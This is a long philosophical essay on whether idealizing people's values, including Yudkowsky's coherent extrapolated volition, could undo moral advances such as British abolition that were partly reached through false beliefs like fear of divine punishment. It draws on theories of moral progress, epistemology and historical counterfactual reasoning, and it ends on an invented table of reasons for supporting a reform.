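# Moral progress reached through false premises, and what an idealization of our values should keep

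## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Idealization, in ethics, means working out what a person or group would value under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. According to several theories, the result determines what that person or group ought to value. Idealization nearly always includes correcting factual errors, but some changes that most people now value, such as the abolition of slavery, had supporters who argued from mistaken beliefs. Correcting those beliefs may also remove the support that rested on them.

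A campaigner in 1780s Britain might oppose the slave trade because he believes God will punish the country for it. He might see the hurricanes that strike the West Indian colonies as a warning, and petition Parliament to end the trade before something worse happens. Historians call this kind of belief judicial providentialism, and *The impact of the "fear of God" on the British abolitionist movement* (2019) examines its part in the campaign.

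Suppose now that the belief is false. No god was about to strike Britain over the trade, and someone shows the campaigner as much to his own satisfaction. What would he want then? He might go on opposing the trade as fiercely as before, having learned by now what it does to people. He might also decide that a distant cruelty is no business of his, and go home. (A reader who shares his religious belief can substitute another one. The difficulty needs only some belief that was both false and important to the change.)

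### Fred and the diamond

Correcting a person's beliefs on their behalf often looks harmless. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred with two boxes in front of him, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he decides to take box A.

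Yudkowsky gives four ways to say what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and picked A only because of his guess. And if he had known one simple fact, he would have picked B. All four are true of Fred, but used as tests they lead to different verdicts on the campaigner. Abolition would not disappoint him, because the trade stops, no disaster follows, and he counts that as success. It is hard to guess whether he would ever regret his part in it. But if he had known in 1785 that no punishment was coming, it is quite possible that he would never have signed a petition. In that case, his abolitionism was a mistake by the fourth test, even though nothing went wrong by the first.

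Fred's case is easy because the correction changes only his means. He still wants a diamond. David Hume described this kind of error in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways: it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or it leads a person to choose means that will not produce the end. Fred made the second kind of error, while the campaigner made the first by fearing a punishment that was never coming. Hume expected such passions to end as soon as the person sees the error. He wrote that he may want a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but once someone convinces him of his mistake, "my longing ceases". Likewise, he becomes indifferent to an action he wills only as a means once he discovers that it will not bring about what he wanted.

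If the campaigner wanted abolition only as a way of keeping Britain safe, then correcting his belief leaves that aim fixed, as it did Fred's, and he drops abolition. Fred's correction harms nobody, but this one harms the people in the ships. The belief may also have led him to see the trade as a sin, and the Africans on board as people he would have to answer for, so that his concern for them grew out of it. In that case he has no aim independent of the error that the correction could leave unchanged. We can't apply Hume's rule until we know whether his concern still depends on the belief or has become independent of it.

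In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) wonders whether too much of idealization's appeal comes from people confusing it with the familiar practice of correcting mistakes about means. He lists eight people whom an idealization might correct, and only Alfred fits that pattern straightforwardly. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, does not know that it is an unconscious robot, and would stop caring in that way if he knew. The campaigner's case also differs from Alfred's, because the correction takes away a reason he had for caring about the enslaved, who are still as real and as capable of suffering as before.

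As Carlsmith points out, human minds don't store their aims in one place. Beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, so idealization has to start from that mixture and can't simply hold the aims fixed while updating everything else.

### Two accounts of better conditions

Philosophers disagree about which conditions count as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists half a dozen proposals, including vivid awareness of everything relevant, faultless deliberation from the motives a person already has, and ideal virtue. Two of these proposals matter most for the campaigner.

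The full-information view holds that a person ought to value what they would value if they knew all the relevant facts. A weaker version requires only that they hold no relevant false beliefs. The weaker version would take away the campaigner's belief about punishment, while under full information he would also learn a great deal, such as what the voyage was like for those below deck and what became of them afterwards. Carlsmith suspects that a being with literally full information would resemble a god more than a well-read human, and he doubts that its opinions should carry much authority for the human it started as.

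Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles, particular judgments and factual beliefs fit together after the person has adjusted each in light of the others. The campaigner who stops believing in divine punishment might keep his judgment that the trade is abominable and look for another principle to support it, or he might give up the judgment. The definition does not settle which he should do, because it does not specify how much weight a firm intuition should have against a simple and elegant theory.

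### The argument in steps

We can use these ideas to state the worry about the campaigner as a short argument. Here, an "advance" is a moral change that people now value, and a "false premise" is a mistaken belief that served as a reason or motive for an advance.

1. The advance is worth keeping.
2. People reached it through a false premise.
3. Idealization removes false premises.
4. So idealization may remove the advance.

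Unwinding is the loss described in step 4. It is most awkward for someone who also thinks that idealization settles what people ought to value. If the advance unwinds, that person has to say it was not worth keeping, which contradicts step 1. They must then give up their judgment about the advance, or the theory, or some detail of how the theory works.

Step 4 follows only as a possibility, because the earlier steps leave several things open. Step 2 is a claim of historical dependence, meaning that without the false premise the advance would not have happened, or not when it did. This does not imply present dependence, which would mean that people today would stop supporting the advance if they gave up the premise. Yudkowsky has an example that shows the difference, though he uses it for another purpose. Fred's people believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and Fred hopes to become one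 who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope deepens over the years, even after Fred learns that the beings are a myth. He can stipulate this because Fred is invented, but people who have left a religion and kept much of its ethics will recognize the pattern.

An advance may also have an independent ground, a reason that stands whether or not the false premise is true. Ottobah Cugoano was kidnapped at thirteen from what is now Ghana and enslaved on a sugar plantation in the West Indies. In 1787 he published an attack on slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano*, he warned that slavery exposed Britain to divine punishment, and that nobody who knew of it could be "innocent and safe" without declaring against it. He also made an argument that stands even without this warning: enslaving people robs them of their liberty, so Britons, who already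 condemned theft, had to condemn slavery as well.

That reply has limits. A reason can be independent of one false belief but depend on another. Cugoano's case for racial equality drew on Scripture, which he read as teaching that God made all nations of one blood, so it would be harder to sustain without any of his religious beliefs than without his warning alone. A good reason also doesn't always move the people who hear it. The campaigner may have heard the argument from theft many times without being moved by it.

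Step 3 also applies to the false beliefs of slavery's defenders. Cugoano was answering writers who claimed that enslaved Africans in the West Indies lived better than the British poor, and that Africans were naturally suited to slavery. An idealization that removed abolitionists' false beliefs would remove these too. We can't tell from Step 2 alone which loss would matter more across a whole population.

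Someone also has to choose the starting point of an idealization, meaning the people and the date whose values it begins from. Yudkowsky imagines the Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he supposes that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and might ask whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He is describing shock at first sight, so the passage is little guide to what they would think after long reflection. Still, their doubt comes from a true belief about consequences. For people who begin with the values of 1800, more information could count against abolition even if none of them had ever believed in divine punishment.

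Abolition looks much safer if the idealization starts from people alive today. But anyone who picks today's population for that reason is choosing the method by the answer it gives.

### Why the question matters

In ethics, the problem bears on a family of theories that Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism. On these theories, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The "because" rules out the view that idealized people merely detect values that exist anyway. If they did, and idealization discarded a moral advance, a philosopher could say that they had failed to detect a real value. A subjectivist has no independent value to check the result against, and can only ask whether the procedure was the right one. The view is attractive partly because it allows people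 to be wrong about what they should value, but this also exposes to correction some convictions that hardly anyone would willingly submit to it.

The question is more pressing for anyone who would hand decisions to an idealized version of people's values. In his essay, Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Extrapolation is idealization that starts from actual people and predicts how their values would change. Yudkowsky is strict about humans doing this to one another. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. He allows the AI to go further, partly because he wants it to account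 for moral growth. It should look far enough ahead to find the ordinary practices of today that people will come to see as crimes, as they came to see slavery.

A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, asks how the ancient Greeks, had they programmed such an AI, could have avoided binding their descendants to Greek values. It suggests an abstract test for which directions of moral change are valid, and its first example of a valid change is one that comes from learning new facts. The campaigner who loses interest in the slave trade on learning that God will not punish Britain seems to pass that test. Considering more arguments and understanding himself better, which are also on the list, might renew his interest, but nothing guarantees it. An AI that misjudged which changes are valid, and acted on that judgment for everybody, might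 leave no one able to reverse the mistake.

The parts of the question depend on one another, so their order matters. The first is whether the change was progress, because if it wasn't, we would have no reason to regret losing it. The people judging this have usually been shaped by the change themselves. The second is how the advance depended on the false belief. British abolition is the main historical test, and toleration, human rights, votes for women and gay rights help show whether the same pattern holds elsewhere. In some of these cases people later gave up the beliefs, so we can look at what happened to the values. We need these answers before we apply the different procedures to the same value, weigh the case for correcting the premise regardless of the consequences, and decide what an idealization should keep.

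## Deciding whether a change reached by mistake is progress

Losing abolition would matter only if abolition was an improvement. Few readers will doubt that it was, but philosophers disagree about what makes a change an improvement, and some of their answers depend on how people came to make it. The campaigner who petitioned against the slave trade because he feared divine punishment may have learned nothing. If so, and if progress requires learning, then perhaps he made no progress that correcting his beliefs could undo.

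### Judging by the result

The philosopher Dale Jamieson gives the simplest definition, that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. This is an outcome view, because only the resulting norms or treatment count. On such a view, abolition was progress because traders stopped shipping people across the Atlantic and owners lost the power to hold them in slavery, whatever the campaigners' reasons were.

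In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer calls this definition essentially correct and warns progressives against being fussy about what drives the changes they want. For example, lab-grown meat might end factory farming even though its buyers want the taste of meat and its makers want money. Sauer's "imperfect allies" are mostly low motives, but the definition applies equally to changes driven by honest mistakes.

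This may count too many changes as progress, since some good changes are pure luck. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), hold that a change is not moral progress in any significant sense if its causes are beyond human control. They imagine a natural environmental change that wipes out many infectious diseases, which would be welcome but strange to call moral progress. Sauer answers that purely natural improvements hardly ever happen. Even the thirty-seven-fold fall in an American's chance of dying by lightning since about 1900 is due in good part to forecasting, medicine and safer wiring. Whoever is right about the imaginary case, abolition is different because people organized, argued and voted for it. Some of them were wrong about God, but that does not make their campaign an accident.

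A more serious difficulty is the standard by which we call the result better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Jamieson calls his own definition the "naïve conception". It works well for people who share a single principle of right action, but most people don't, so he relies on clear cases, such as the abolition of slavery. He notes that utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists can all explain why these were improvements, but concedes that his list may reflect his own liberal culture.

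### Judging by the route

The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi wants to avoid relying on such a list. In *Progress and Regression* (2025) she argues that progress is a way of changing, in which a society meets a crisis, learns from the experience, and becomes able to solve problems it could not solve before. It regresses when it fails to learn or shuts out experience. She prefers this process view partly for political reasons. If progress means approaching a fixed goal, the societies that chose the goal can rank all the others, and colonial powers used such rankings to excuse conquest.

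Jaeggi counts the end of slavery in the United States as progress, but she ties progress to learning, and some people opposed slavery because of false beliefs. A reader who found out what happened on the slave ships and stopped believing that slaves were contented learned something in her sense, while a campaigner who thought a hurricane was a warning against slavery was simply mistaken. If both signed the same petition, a historian would apparently have to work out how much each kind of thinking contributed to the result before calling it progress. It is hard to see why that proportion should matter to anyone who was spared the voyage.

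Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies to Jaeggi that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. His example of learning without progress is the Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and who were using experience to solve what they saw as a problem. Gay marriage was progress, but it required no new capacity for solving problems, because it opened an existing institution to people whom the law had kept out for no good reason. Sauer also cites the banning of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, but this is a poor example because regulators acted after doctors had connected the drug with the defects, which looks a lot like learning. His example of a man who stops taking crystal meth is stronger, because the man would be better off even if someone had forced him to stop.

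Jaeggi could answer that the men at Wannsee were not learning in her sense, which includes correcting one's own biases and self-deceptions. Michael Fuerstein (2025) anticipates this kind of answer in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, arguing that to call a belief a self-deception, we need some standard of accuracy besides the learning process itself. Supporters of Donald Trump, or of the German party AfD, would say experience has taught them that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he would explain why by pointing to facts about immigration and to moral claims, rather than to how they learned.

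He adds that a worldview can expand through new falsehoods as easily as through new truths. The campaigner's false belief about punishment widened his outlook by tying his own safety to the treatment of strangers thousands of miles away. If only accurate expansion counts as progress, his doesn't qualify. But if it counts because it led him to oppose a great wrong, then we are judging it by its outcome after all.

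Fuerstein argues that any theory strong enough to yield clear verdicts within one society will also support comparisons between societies, such as Sweden and Pakistan on the position of women. He accepts this consequence, which Jaeggi hoped to avoid, and calls it "weak hegemony". Neither he nor Sauer thinks that it gives anyone the right to coerce others.

Fuerstein recommends an alternative from the American philosopher John Dewey, who defines progress as an improvement in people's reflective satisfaction with their social order. This satisfaction must come from thoughtful deliberation, good information and sympathy with others, and everyone's frustrations count equally. The view judges a change by its outcome, but true beliefs still matter. A change made on bad information can be progress if people remain satisfied with it when they have good information. Abolition easily qualifies once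 we count the satisfaction of the formerly enslaved. On Fuerstein's reading of Dewey, the process matters mainly because it makes the satisfaction durable. A false belief could undermine that, since people who are content because of an error may stop being content when it is corrected.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher in Dewey's tradition, has a version that relies on a hypothetical process. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a solution to a moral problem is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy. The Parliament that received the campaigner's petition was nothing like that, and no enslaved person sat in it, but people in an ideal conversation could still endorse abolition. Kitcher's test therefore allows a change reached by mistake to count as progress. But the test is itself a form of idealization,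 so anyone who worries that idealization might discard abolition can't use it as an independent check.

### Better reasoning and better conduct

Buchanan and Powell take a position between these. They tentatively suggest that better moral reasoning and clearer moral concepts are epistemic progress, meaning a gain in knowledge or understanding. On their view, such gains are moral progress only to the extent that they lead to better compliance with moral norms, better motives or stronger virtues. A country that refuted every argument for slavery but kept its slaves would have made only epistemic progress.

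A country that ends slavery for bad reasons has not necessarily made moral progress in the strong sense, which Buchanan and Powell reserve for changes in which people improve or exercise their moral capacities. They also distinguish complying with a norm from merely conforming to it. Someone who goes without slave-grown sugar only because the shop has run out is merely conforming to the norm against using it.

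The campaigner is harder to classify. If he signs the petition only to guard against disaster, as he might insure his house, he too is only conforming. But he believed that God would punish Britain because the trade was wicked, so he must have either judged it wicked himself or accepted somebody else's judgment. If he judged it himself, he exercised a moral capacity and reached a true belief about the trade, which formed part of his false belief about divine punishment.

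The means also matter to Buchanan and Powell. They call progress "clean" when people achieve it without serious moral harm. They say Britain ended slavery without bloodshed, and contrast this with the United States, where the Civil War killed around 700,000 combatants. Their description of Britain leaves out the rebellions in its colonies. People might one day refuse to call a change progress unless it came about cleanly. Even then, a sincere mistake would count little against the change. A campaign that knowingly lied to the public would be worse, since it would wrong the people it deceived.

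In *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* (2025), Matilde Liberti asks whether moral progress requires more accurate moral judgments, which she calls epistemic progress. Most philosophers in the field assume that it does. But Michael Klenk and Hanno Sauer argued in 2021 that people can't keep irrelevant influences, such as stress, wording, or the language they're thinking in, out of their moral judgments. If accurate judgment is necessary and people can't achieve it, full moral progress is impossible.

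Liberti considers three ways accurate judgment might relate to moral progress. It might be both necessary and sufficient, but then full moral progress is out of reach, because people can at best manage their intellectual vices. It might be necessary but require motivation as well, since people often know better than they act. She finds this view promising. Or it might be neither necessary nor sufficient. She develops this last possibility with an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a mother finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile. The mother suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple, although her own outward behaviour, always polite, never changes. On Liberti's reading, the mother makes moral progress by turning her attention away from herself, and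 her more accurate judgment follows from that.

On this account, a false belief might help someone by prompting him to look more closely. The campaigner who wants to know what God is angry about may read a surgeon's description of a slave ship and start to see the people in it. But he might just as well keep worrying about Britain, which is close to the self-concern that Murdoch thought stops us from seeing others. On Liberti's version, the worry itself doesn't count as progress.

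The more common assumption, that accurate judgment comes first, is more favorable to him than it first appears. It requires accurate moral judgments, and he was right that the trade was abominable, though he lacked a sound reason for thinking so. Epistemologists have used much simpler examples to study whether a person can know something they inferred from a false premise.

### The miscounted audience

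In a 2005 example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that there are enough handouts. There are actually 52 people, because one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. The conclusion is still true, and it seems natural to say that the speaker knows it. Warfield takes this as a case of knowledge that comes from a falsehood.

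One explanation is that a truth close to the false premise supports the same conclusion. There are approximately 53 people in the room, and the speaker presumably believes this too. The conclusion also has a wide margin for error, since there would have been enough copies even if the count had been 47 too low. If the speaker had brought exactly 53 copies, there would still have been enough for the 52 people present, but the speaker could hardly have known this from a count that might be off by a few.

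Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, argue that the speaker's knowledge doesn't depend on the false belief at all. On their account, the speaker relies on two truths, that the count came to 53 and that a count like this is accurate to within about five people, and can infer from these that there are fewer than 100. If the speaker also believes that there are exactly 53, that belief plays no part in the inference, so the speaker has knowledge despite a falsehood. They think that a false claim can't be evidence for anything. They also point out that people sometimes reason from a false premise to a conclusion that is true only by luck, and that anyone who agrees with Warfield has to explain why those people lack knowledge when his speaker has it.

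They treat an example of Peter Klein's similarly. Virginia's parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve, and she infers that there will be presents in the morning. Her premise is stronger than it needs to be, because she also knows that there were presents in earlier years, which is reason enough to expect them again. In a related example about guessing the height of a tree, they add that a person who has no weaker, true belief of this kind, and no other relevant knowledge, does not know the conclusion.

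We can ask Hofmann and Kohl's question about moral arguments too, though they are not writing about ethics. The closest match to the handouts case is an error of quantity. For example, a campaigner who believes 60 captives died on a voyage, when 52 did, has as much reason to condemn it as he thinks he has.

Ottobah Cugoano's belief that God made all nations of one blood is more like Virginia's. If we take God out of it, we are left with the claim that all human beings share a common ancestry. That is true, and it counts against the idea that Africans are a separate kind of creature made for servitude. The belief that God will punish Britain for the slave trade also has a nearby truth, that the trade is a great wrong, and this is enough to conclude that Britain should stop.

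Some people believed that more hurricanes would strike unless Britain ended the trade, and no weaker version of that belief is both true and a reason for Britain to act. A campaigner who cared only about hurricanes reached the right policy by luck and did not know that it was right. He could have signed the same petition as a man who thought the trade a sin, and used the same words about divine anger.

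Even when there is a nearby truth, it may not motivate anyone to act. The speaker with the handouts can fall back on "about 53" without losing anything, but a man who stops fearing punishment may agree that the trade is a great wrong and do nothing more about it.

### Whether every age approves of itself

So far we have assumed that abolition made things better. A sceptic will say that of course we think so, since we grew up with the values that won. In *Value evolution*, Phil Goetz directs this argument at Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he thinks appeals to people who believe that reflection has improved morality and would continue to do so. He argues that there can be no evidence of improvement, because evidence has to be something that could have turned out otherwise. He challenges readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that the values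 of centuries ago were better than its own, yet does not change. He thinks this is impossible, because such a society would already have adopted the older values. Every society will therefore see its past as progress towards its own values, even if those values have only drifted.

Goetz also claims that people adopt new values when it profits the powerful. He argues that the northern United States could condemn slavery because its short growing season made slaves a poor investment, and that the Civil War began as machines were making slavery uneconomic elsewhere. Commenters on his essay dispute this history with some success. Machines did not pick most cotton until the mid-twentieth century, and most tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery before the United States did.

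As a counterexample to the main argument, another commenter says that for much of history people believed in moral decline, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. Someone replies that those people thought their ancestors had lived up to the same standards more faithfully, not that their ancestors had had better standards. This reply saves a narrower form of Goetz's claim.

Scott Alexander's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) presents a related case as a dialogue criticizing the philosopher Michael Huemer. Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) argues that values have become more liberal over human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. The sceptic in the dialogue points out that neckties have also spread around the world, and that an observer in 1750, looking back on three centuries of European conquest, could have used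 the same reasoning to declare colonialism a moral truth. She suggests other causes for the liberal trend, including wealth, fewer infectious diseases, and a lack of temptation. Northerners, for example, found slavery easy to condemn because cotton didn't grow in the North, while Southerners in cotton-growing areas defended it.

The economist Robin Hanson attributes the trend to rising wealth. Huemer had already replied that evolution has had no time to select a gene that makes people liberal only in rich societies, because until recently there were none. Alexander's sceptic asks which gene makes us take an aeroplane when we are in a hurry. Her argument seems stronger to me, since people adjust to circumstances without a special gene for it. But she eventually allows that concern about harm may be the value that would always have prevailed, other things being equal, and that other things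 have only now become equal. That is a large concession, because it would mean that people turn against slavery when they have no material incentive to tolerate it.

These are debunking arguments, which try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. They weaken Huemer's inference from the trend to the truth of liberalism. They have less force against someone who condemns slavery because of what it did to the enslaved, since that person is not inferring anything from a trend. Sauer argues similarly that we call falling infant mortality progress because it is bad when children die.

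Sauer also replies to the sceptic that disagreement with the past is not symmetrical, because societies that have tried both ways tend to prefer one of them. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is an awkward case for him. One of Goetz's commenters recounts that the revolutionary government abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, Napoleon restored it, and France had to abolish it again in 1848.

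His other reply is stronger, and it helps with France too. The people who approved of slavery were never the whole society, although Goetz writes as if a society had one set of values and approved of them. A great many people who lived under slavery when it was lawful, including Cugoano, thought it wrong, and Napoleon restored it without asking the people he was re-enslaving what they preferred. So when we judge that abolition was an improvement, we are not just approving of our own age's values.

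Buchanan and Powell argue that people judge moral change more reliably when they have good information, hear from those affected, and deal with one another as equals. Where the law keeps a group out of school, for example, its members have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience will seem to confirm that they can't learn. The argument is somewhat circular, as Buchanan and Powell acknowledge in the case of human rights, because the best conditions for judging whether those rights are an improvement are ones in which people already have them to a fair degree. A defender of hierarchy could object to that, but would find it harder to object to good information or to explain why enslaved people should have no say in whether slavery was acceptable.

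Even so, Buchanan and Powell want every list of moral advances to be provisional, and they think this applies at least as strongly to anyone who defines valid norms as the output of an ideal procedure. For such a person, "abolition was progress" is partly a guess about what the procedure would produce. If an idealization discarded abolition, an idealizing subjectivist could object only by treating a firm present conviction as evidence against the procedure.

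## Working out how an advance depended on a false belief

Even if abolition was an improvement, we don't know whether correcting the campaigner's belief would undo it. He may have opposed the slave trade because he feared divine punishment, or he may have already opposed it and feared punishment as well. The same uncertainty comes up with other advances. To reduce it, we check that the premise was false and find out what role it played. Then we ask whether the advance depended on the premise at the time, whether it still does, and where the other reasons for the advance came from.

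### Whether the premise was false

Events show that some premises are false. According to the historian John Coffey's *William Wilberforce and the Ambiguities of Christian Antislavery* (2024), the British abolitionists expected that once owners could no longer buy new captives, they would have to treat the people they already held better, and slavery would gradually give way to freedom. Parliament ended the trade in 1807, but almost 800,000 people remained enslaved in the British Caribbean, and it took another Act, in 1833, to abolish slavery there. The prediction had no deadline, so someone could have kept believing it, but by the late 1810s the campaign's own leaders had begun to doubt it.

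Other premises become less likely as evidence comes in. Abolitionists borrowed Adam Smith's view that free labour is more productive than slave labour in the long run. No single event could settle the question, and the answer may differ by crop and colony. Correcting such a premise means lowering someone's confidence in it, which may not change what they support. A man who backed a reform when he was 90 percent sure of its benefits might still back it at 40 percent if he gave up little by doing so.

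People still dispute whether religious premises are true, but the problem of unwinding doesn't depend on atheism. Coffey describes the British movement against the slave trade as a coalition that ran from Unitarians, who deny the Trinity, to high church Anglicans, who affirm it, so they can't all have been right about God. Their disagreement about the Trinity matters here only if somebody opposed the trade because of it. Disagreements about whether God intervenes in human affairs are more relevant. Evangelicals, the revivalist Protestants who became central to the campaign, thought that God judged nations for their conduct. James Stephen, a lawyer who became the campaign's chief strategist, had believed in his youth that Providence was distant and took little interest in human affairs. Anyone who accepts one of these views has to say that people who held the other were mistaken. An idealization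 would have to take a side or leave both beliefs alone, because the disagreement doesn't show which one to correct.

The historian Quentin Skinner argues in *Visions of Politics* that whether a belief is true is irrelevant to explaining why people held it. He calls it "fatal to good historical practice" to explain a belief as a failure of reasoning because we judge it false. Whether a belief is rational for someone depends largely on what else they believe. A man in 1785 whose parents, clergyman and Bible all told him that God punishes nations had ordinary grounds for thinking so. Judging his belief false also doesn't tell us how much it influenced what he did.

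### What the belief did

If the belief was his only reason for thinking the trade wrong, correcting it leaves his conclusion without support.

The belief may instead have been his motive for acting on a conclusion he had already reached. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that anyone in any period who reflected on slavery could see that it was wrong, but could also see "that's how the world works". He compares this with eating meat, which he thinks we know to be unethical and do anyway. For people in that position, fear of punishment could make it urgent to act. If they lose the fear, they will still condemn the trade, but perhaps only in private conversation.

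A belief can also be used to persuade other people, and then it matters more whether the audience holds it than whether the speaker does. Finally, a shared belief can hold a movement together. In 1823 Thomas Clarkson, a leading campaigner, advised building a new antislavery network from the mailing lists of the Bible Society, the Wesleyan Methodists and the Church Missionary Society. Shared religion gave these people meetings, mailing lists and trust, whether or not it gave them a reason to oppose slavery.

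Once a reform has become law, a general reluctance to go back may be enough to keep it, even if passing it took a frightened public and a well-organized movement. An advance can therefore outlive a false belief more easily if the belief motivated supporters or held them together than if it is still people's only reason for supporting the advance.

Historians look for the role of a belief partly by comparing what people said in public with what they wrote in private. William Wilberforce, who spoke for the abolition campaign in Parliament, played down religion in his speeches because other members resented sermons. In 1806 Stephen devised a strategy that presented abolition as a war measure against France. Someone who read only the parliamentary record might conclude that religion hardly mattered. But in an unpublished diary entry from 1818, Wilberforce wrote that he was uneasy about what to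 do in the West Indies, listed passages from the Hebrew prophets against oppression, and concluded that he must "set to Work". Religion looks like a motive here, since he had opposed the slave trade for decades and was deciding what to do next. Private papers can mislead too. Wilberforce also kept a spiritual journal to examine his soul, and a man doing that is likely to notice his religious motives more than his worldly ones.

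*Moral principles and social change* (Skinner, 2012) attributes to Sir Lewis Namier, an influential historian of British politics, the view that politicians' professed ideals are rationalizations and therefore play no part in causing what they do. The inference is weak, because even an insincere politician needs an argument that other people will accept. A review in The New York Review of Books describes Skinner's example of Viscount Bolingbroke, who opposed Robert Walpole's government in the eighteenth century. Bolingbroke had to attack the government's corruption and its reliance on a standing army, because political theorists at the time identified these as the tools of absolute rulers. Similarly, a widespread false belief could determine which reforms politicians were able to defend, even if none of them held it.

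Timing also helps, since a belief can't be someone's original reason for a conclusion they reached before adopting that belief. Stephen wrote that he already considered slavery the greatest evil ever to afflict humanity when he still despised evangelical religion as narrow-minded. He said it would be nearer the truth that his hatred of slavery "made me a Christian". But he was writing in 1830 to answer opponents who attributed his views to religious enthusiasm, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. Even if he was right about the order, religion may have influenced his views later. Coffey thinks that evangelical faith intensified and reframed arguments that Stephen and Wilberforce already knew.

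The remaining comparison is with people who lacked the belief, or who held it and drew a different conclusion. Members of the liberal intelligentsia, such as the Whig politician Charles James Fox, supported abolition. George Whitefield, a founder of the evangelical revival, bought enslaved Africans to work the land of his orphanage in Georgia. According to Coffey, most scholars now regard the link between evangelicalism and antislavery as "contingent rather than necessary". These cases are evidence against the idea that evangelical faith naturally leads to abolitionism. They are weaker evidence that the British campaign could have succeeded without evangelicals, because Fox could bring votes in Parliament but not a national network of chapels.

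### Whether the advance needed the belief then

To say that an advance depended on a false belief is to make a claim about what would have happened without that belief. The historian E. H. Carr distrusted such counterfactual claims and called them "parlour games". In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2015) replies that nearly every causal claim implies a counterfactual one. He sets out standards for judging counterfactual claims, several of which build on earlier work by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin.

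A claim that an advance depended on a false belief has to be precise. "Without religion there would have been no abolition" leaves open which belief is missing, who lacks it, and whether "abolition" means the Act of 1807, the Act of 1833 or the end of slavery everywhere.

The imagined change should also be small. Levy's example is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had been president. Changing a few ballots in Florida would have made him president, although one detailed study concludes that he would probably have gone to war as well. Cultural attitudes are much harder to remove with a small change, because they develop gradually and whatever removed them would have changed much else. A Britain in which nobody believed that God punishes nations would have had a different history for centuries before 1787.

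We could make a smaller change by supposing that Wilberforce never had his religious awakening. It began in 1785 on a tour of Europe, when he read the Greek New Testament with a devout companion, and it might easily not have happened. But this would remove only one man's faith. Levy quotes the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint that major counterfactuals change too much to explain what happened and minor ones change too little. Levy thinks Schroeder underestimates how much small events can matter. That answer is fair for counterfactuals about presidents and assassinations, but less fair for one about a belief that thousands of petitioners shared.

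The assumptions also have to be consistent with one another, a requirement that philosophers call cotenability. The economist Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads by supposing, among other things, that people would have developed the automobile instead. Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology for automobiles could have built railroads. A historian who imagines the antislavery campaign without its religious beliefs could make the same mistake by assuming that the campaign still had the Bible Society's mailing list, which would not have existed without those beliefs.

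Predictions get less reliable as the chain of events gets longer. If an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. So it is easier to defend the claim that Parliament would not have ended the slave trade in 1807 than any claim about slavery two centuries later. Brown rejects arguments that abolition was bound to come eventually, and the podcast 80,000 Hours infers that a world in which slavery was still widespread in 2023 "isn't so far-fetched". By Levy's standards, we can accept that such a world was possible without having much idea how likely it was.

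The same advance might also have happened later without the false belief. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser during the Vietnam War, used similar reasoning to dismiss the idea that a Vietcong attack at Pleiku in 1965 had caused America to escalate. "Pleikus are like streetcars", he said, because another would soon come along. If fear of divine punishment had not roused the British public in the 1780s, a scandal on a slave ship or a colonial rebellion might have roused it a few years later. The belief would then have affected only the date of abolition, though that mattered enormously to the people enslaved in those years.

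Levy's last requirement is to test a counterfactual against its strongest rival. Someone who thinks abolition needed the fear of God should compare that claim with, for example, the claim that Stephen's war argument would have been enough.

### Whether the advance needs the belief now

How much a reform depends on a false belief today can differ greatly from how much it did when it was adopted. In an invented example, a community of 100 people adopts a reform by simple majority. Some supporters rely on a false belief, some have a reason that doesn't depend on it, and some have both. Two generations later, people's reasons for supporting the reform have changed.

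| Reason for supporting the reform | At adoption | Two generations later |
|---|---|---|
| False belief alone | 35 | 10 |
| False belief and independent ground | 10 | 30 |
| Independent ground alone | 10 | 45 |
| **Total in favour** | **55** | **85** |
| **In favour without the false belief** | **20** | **75** |

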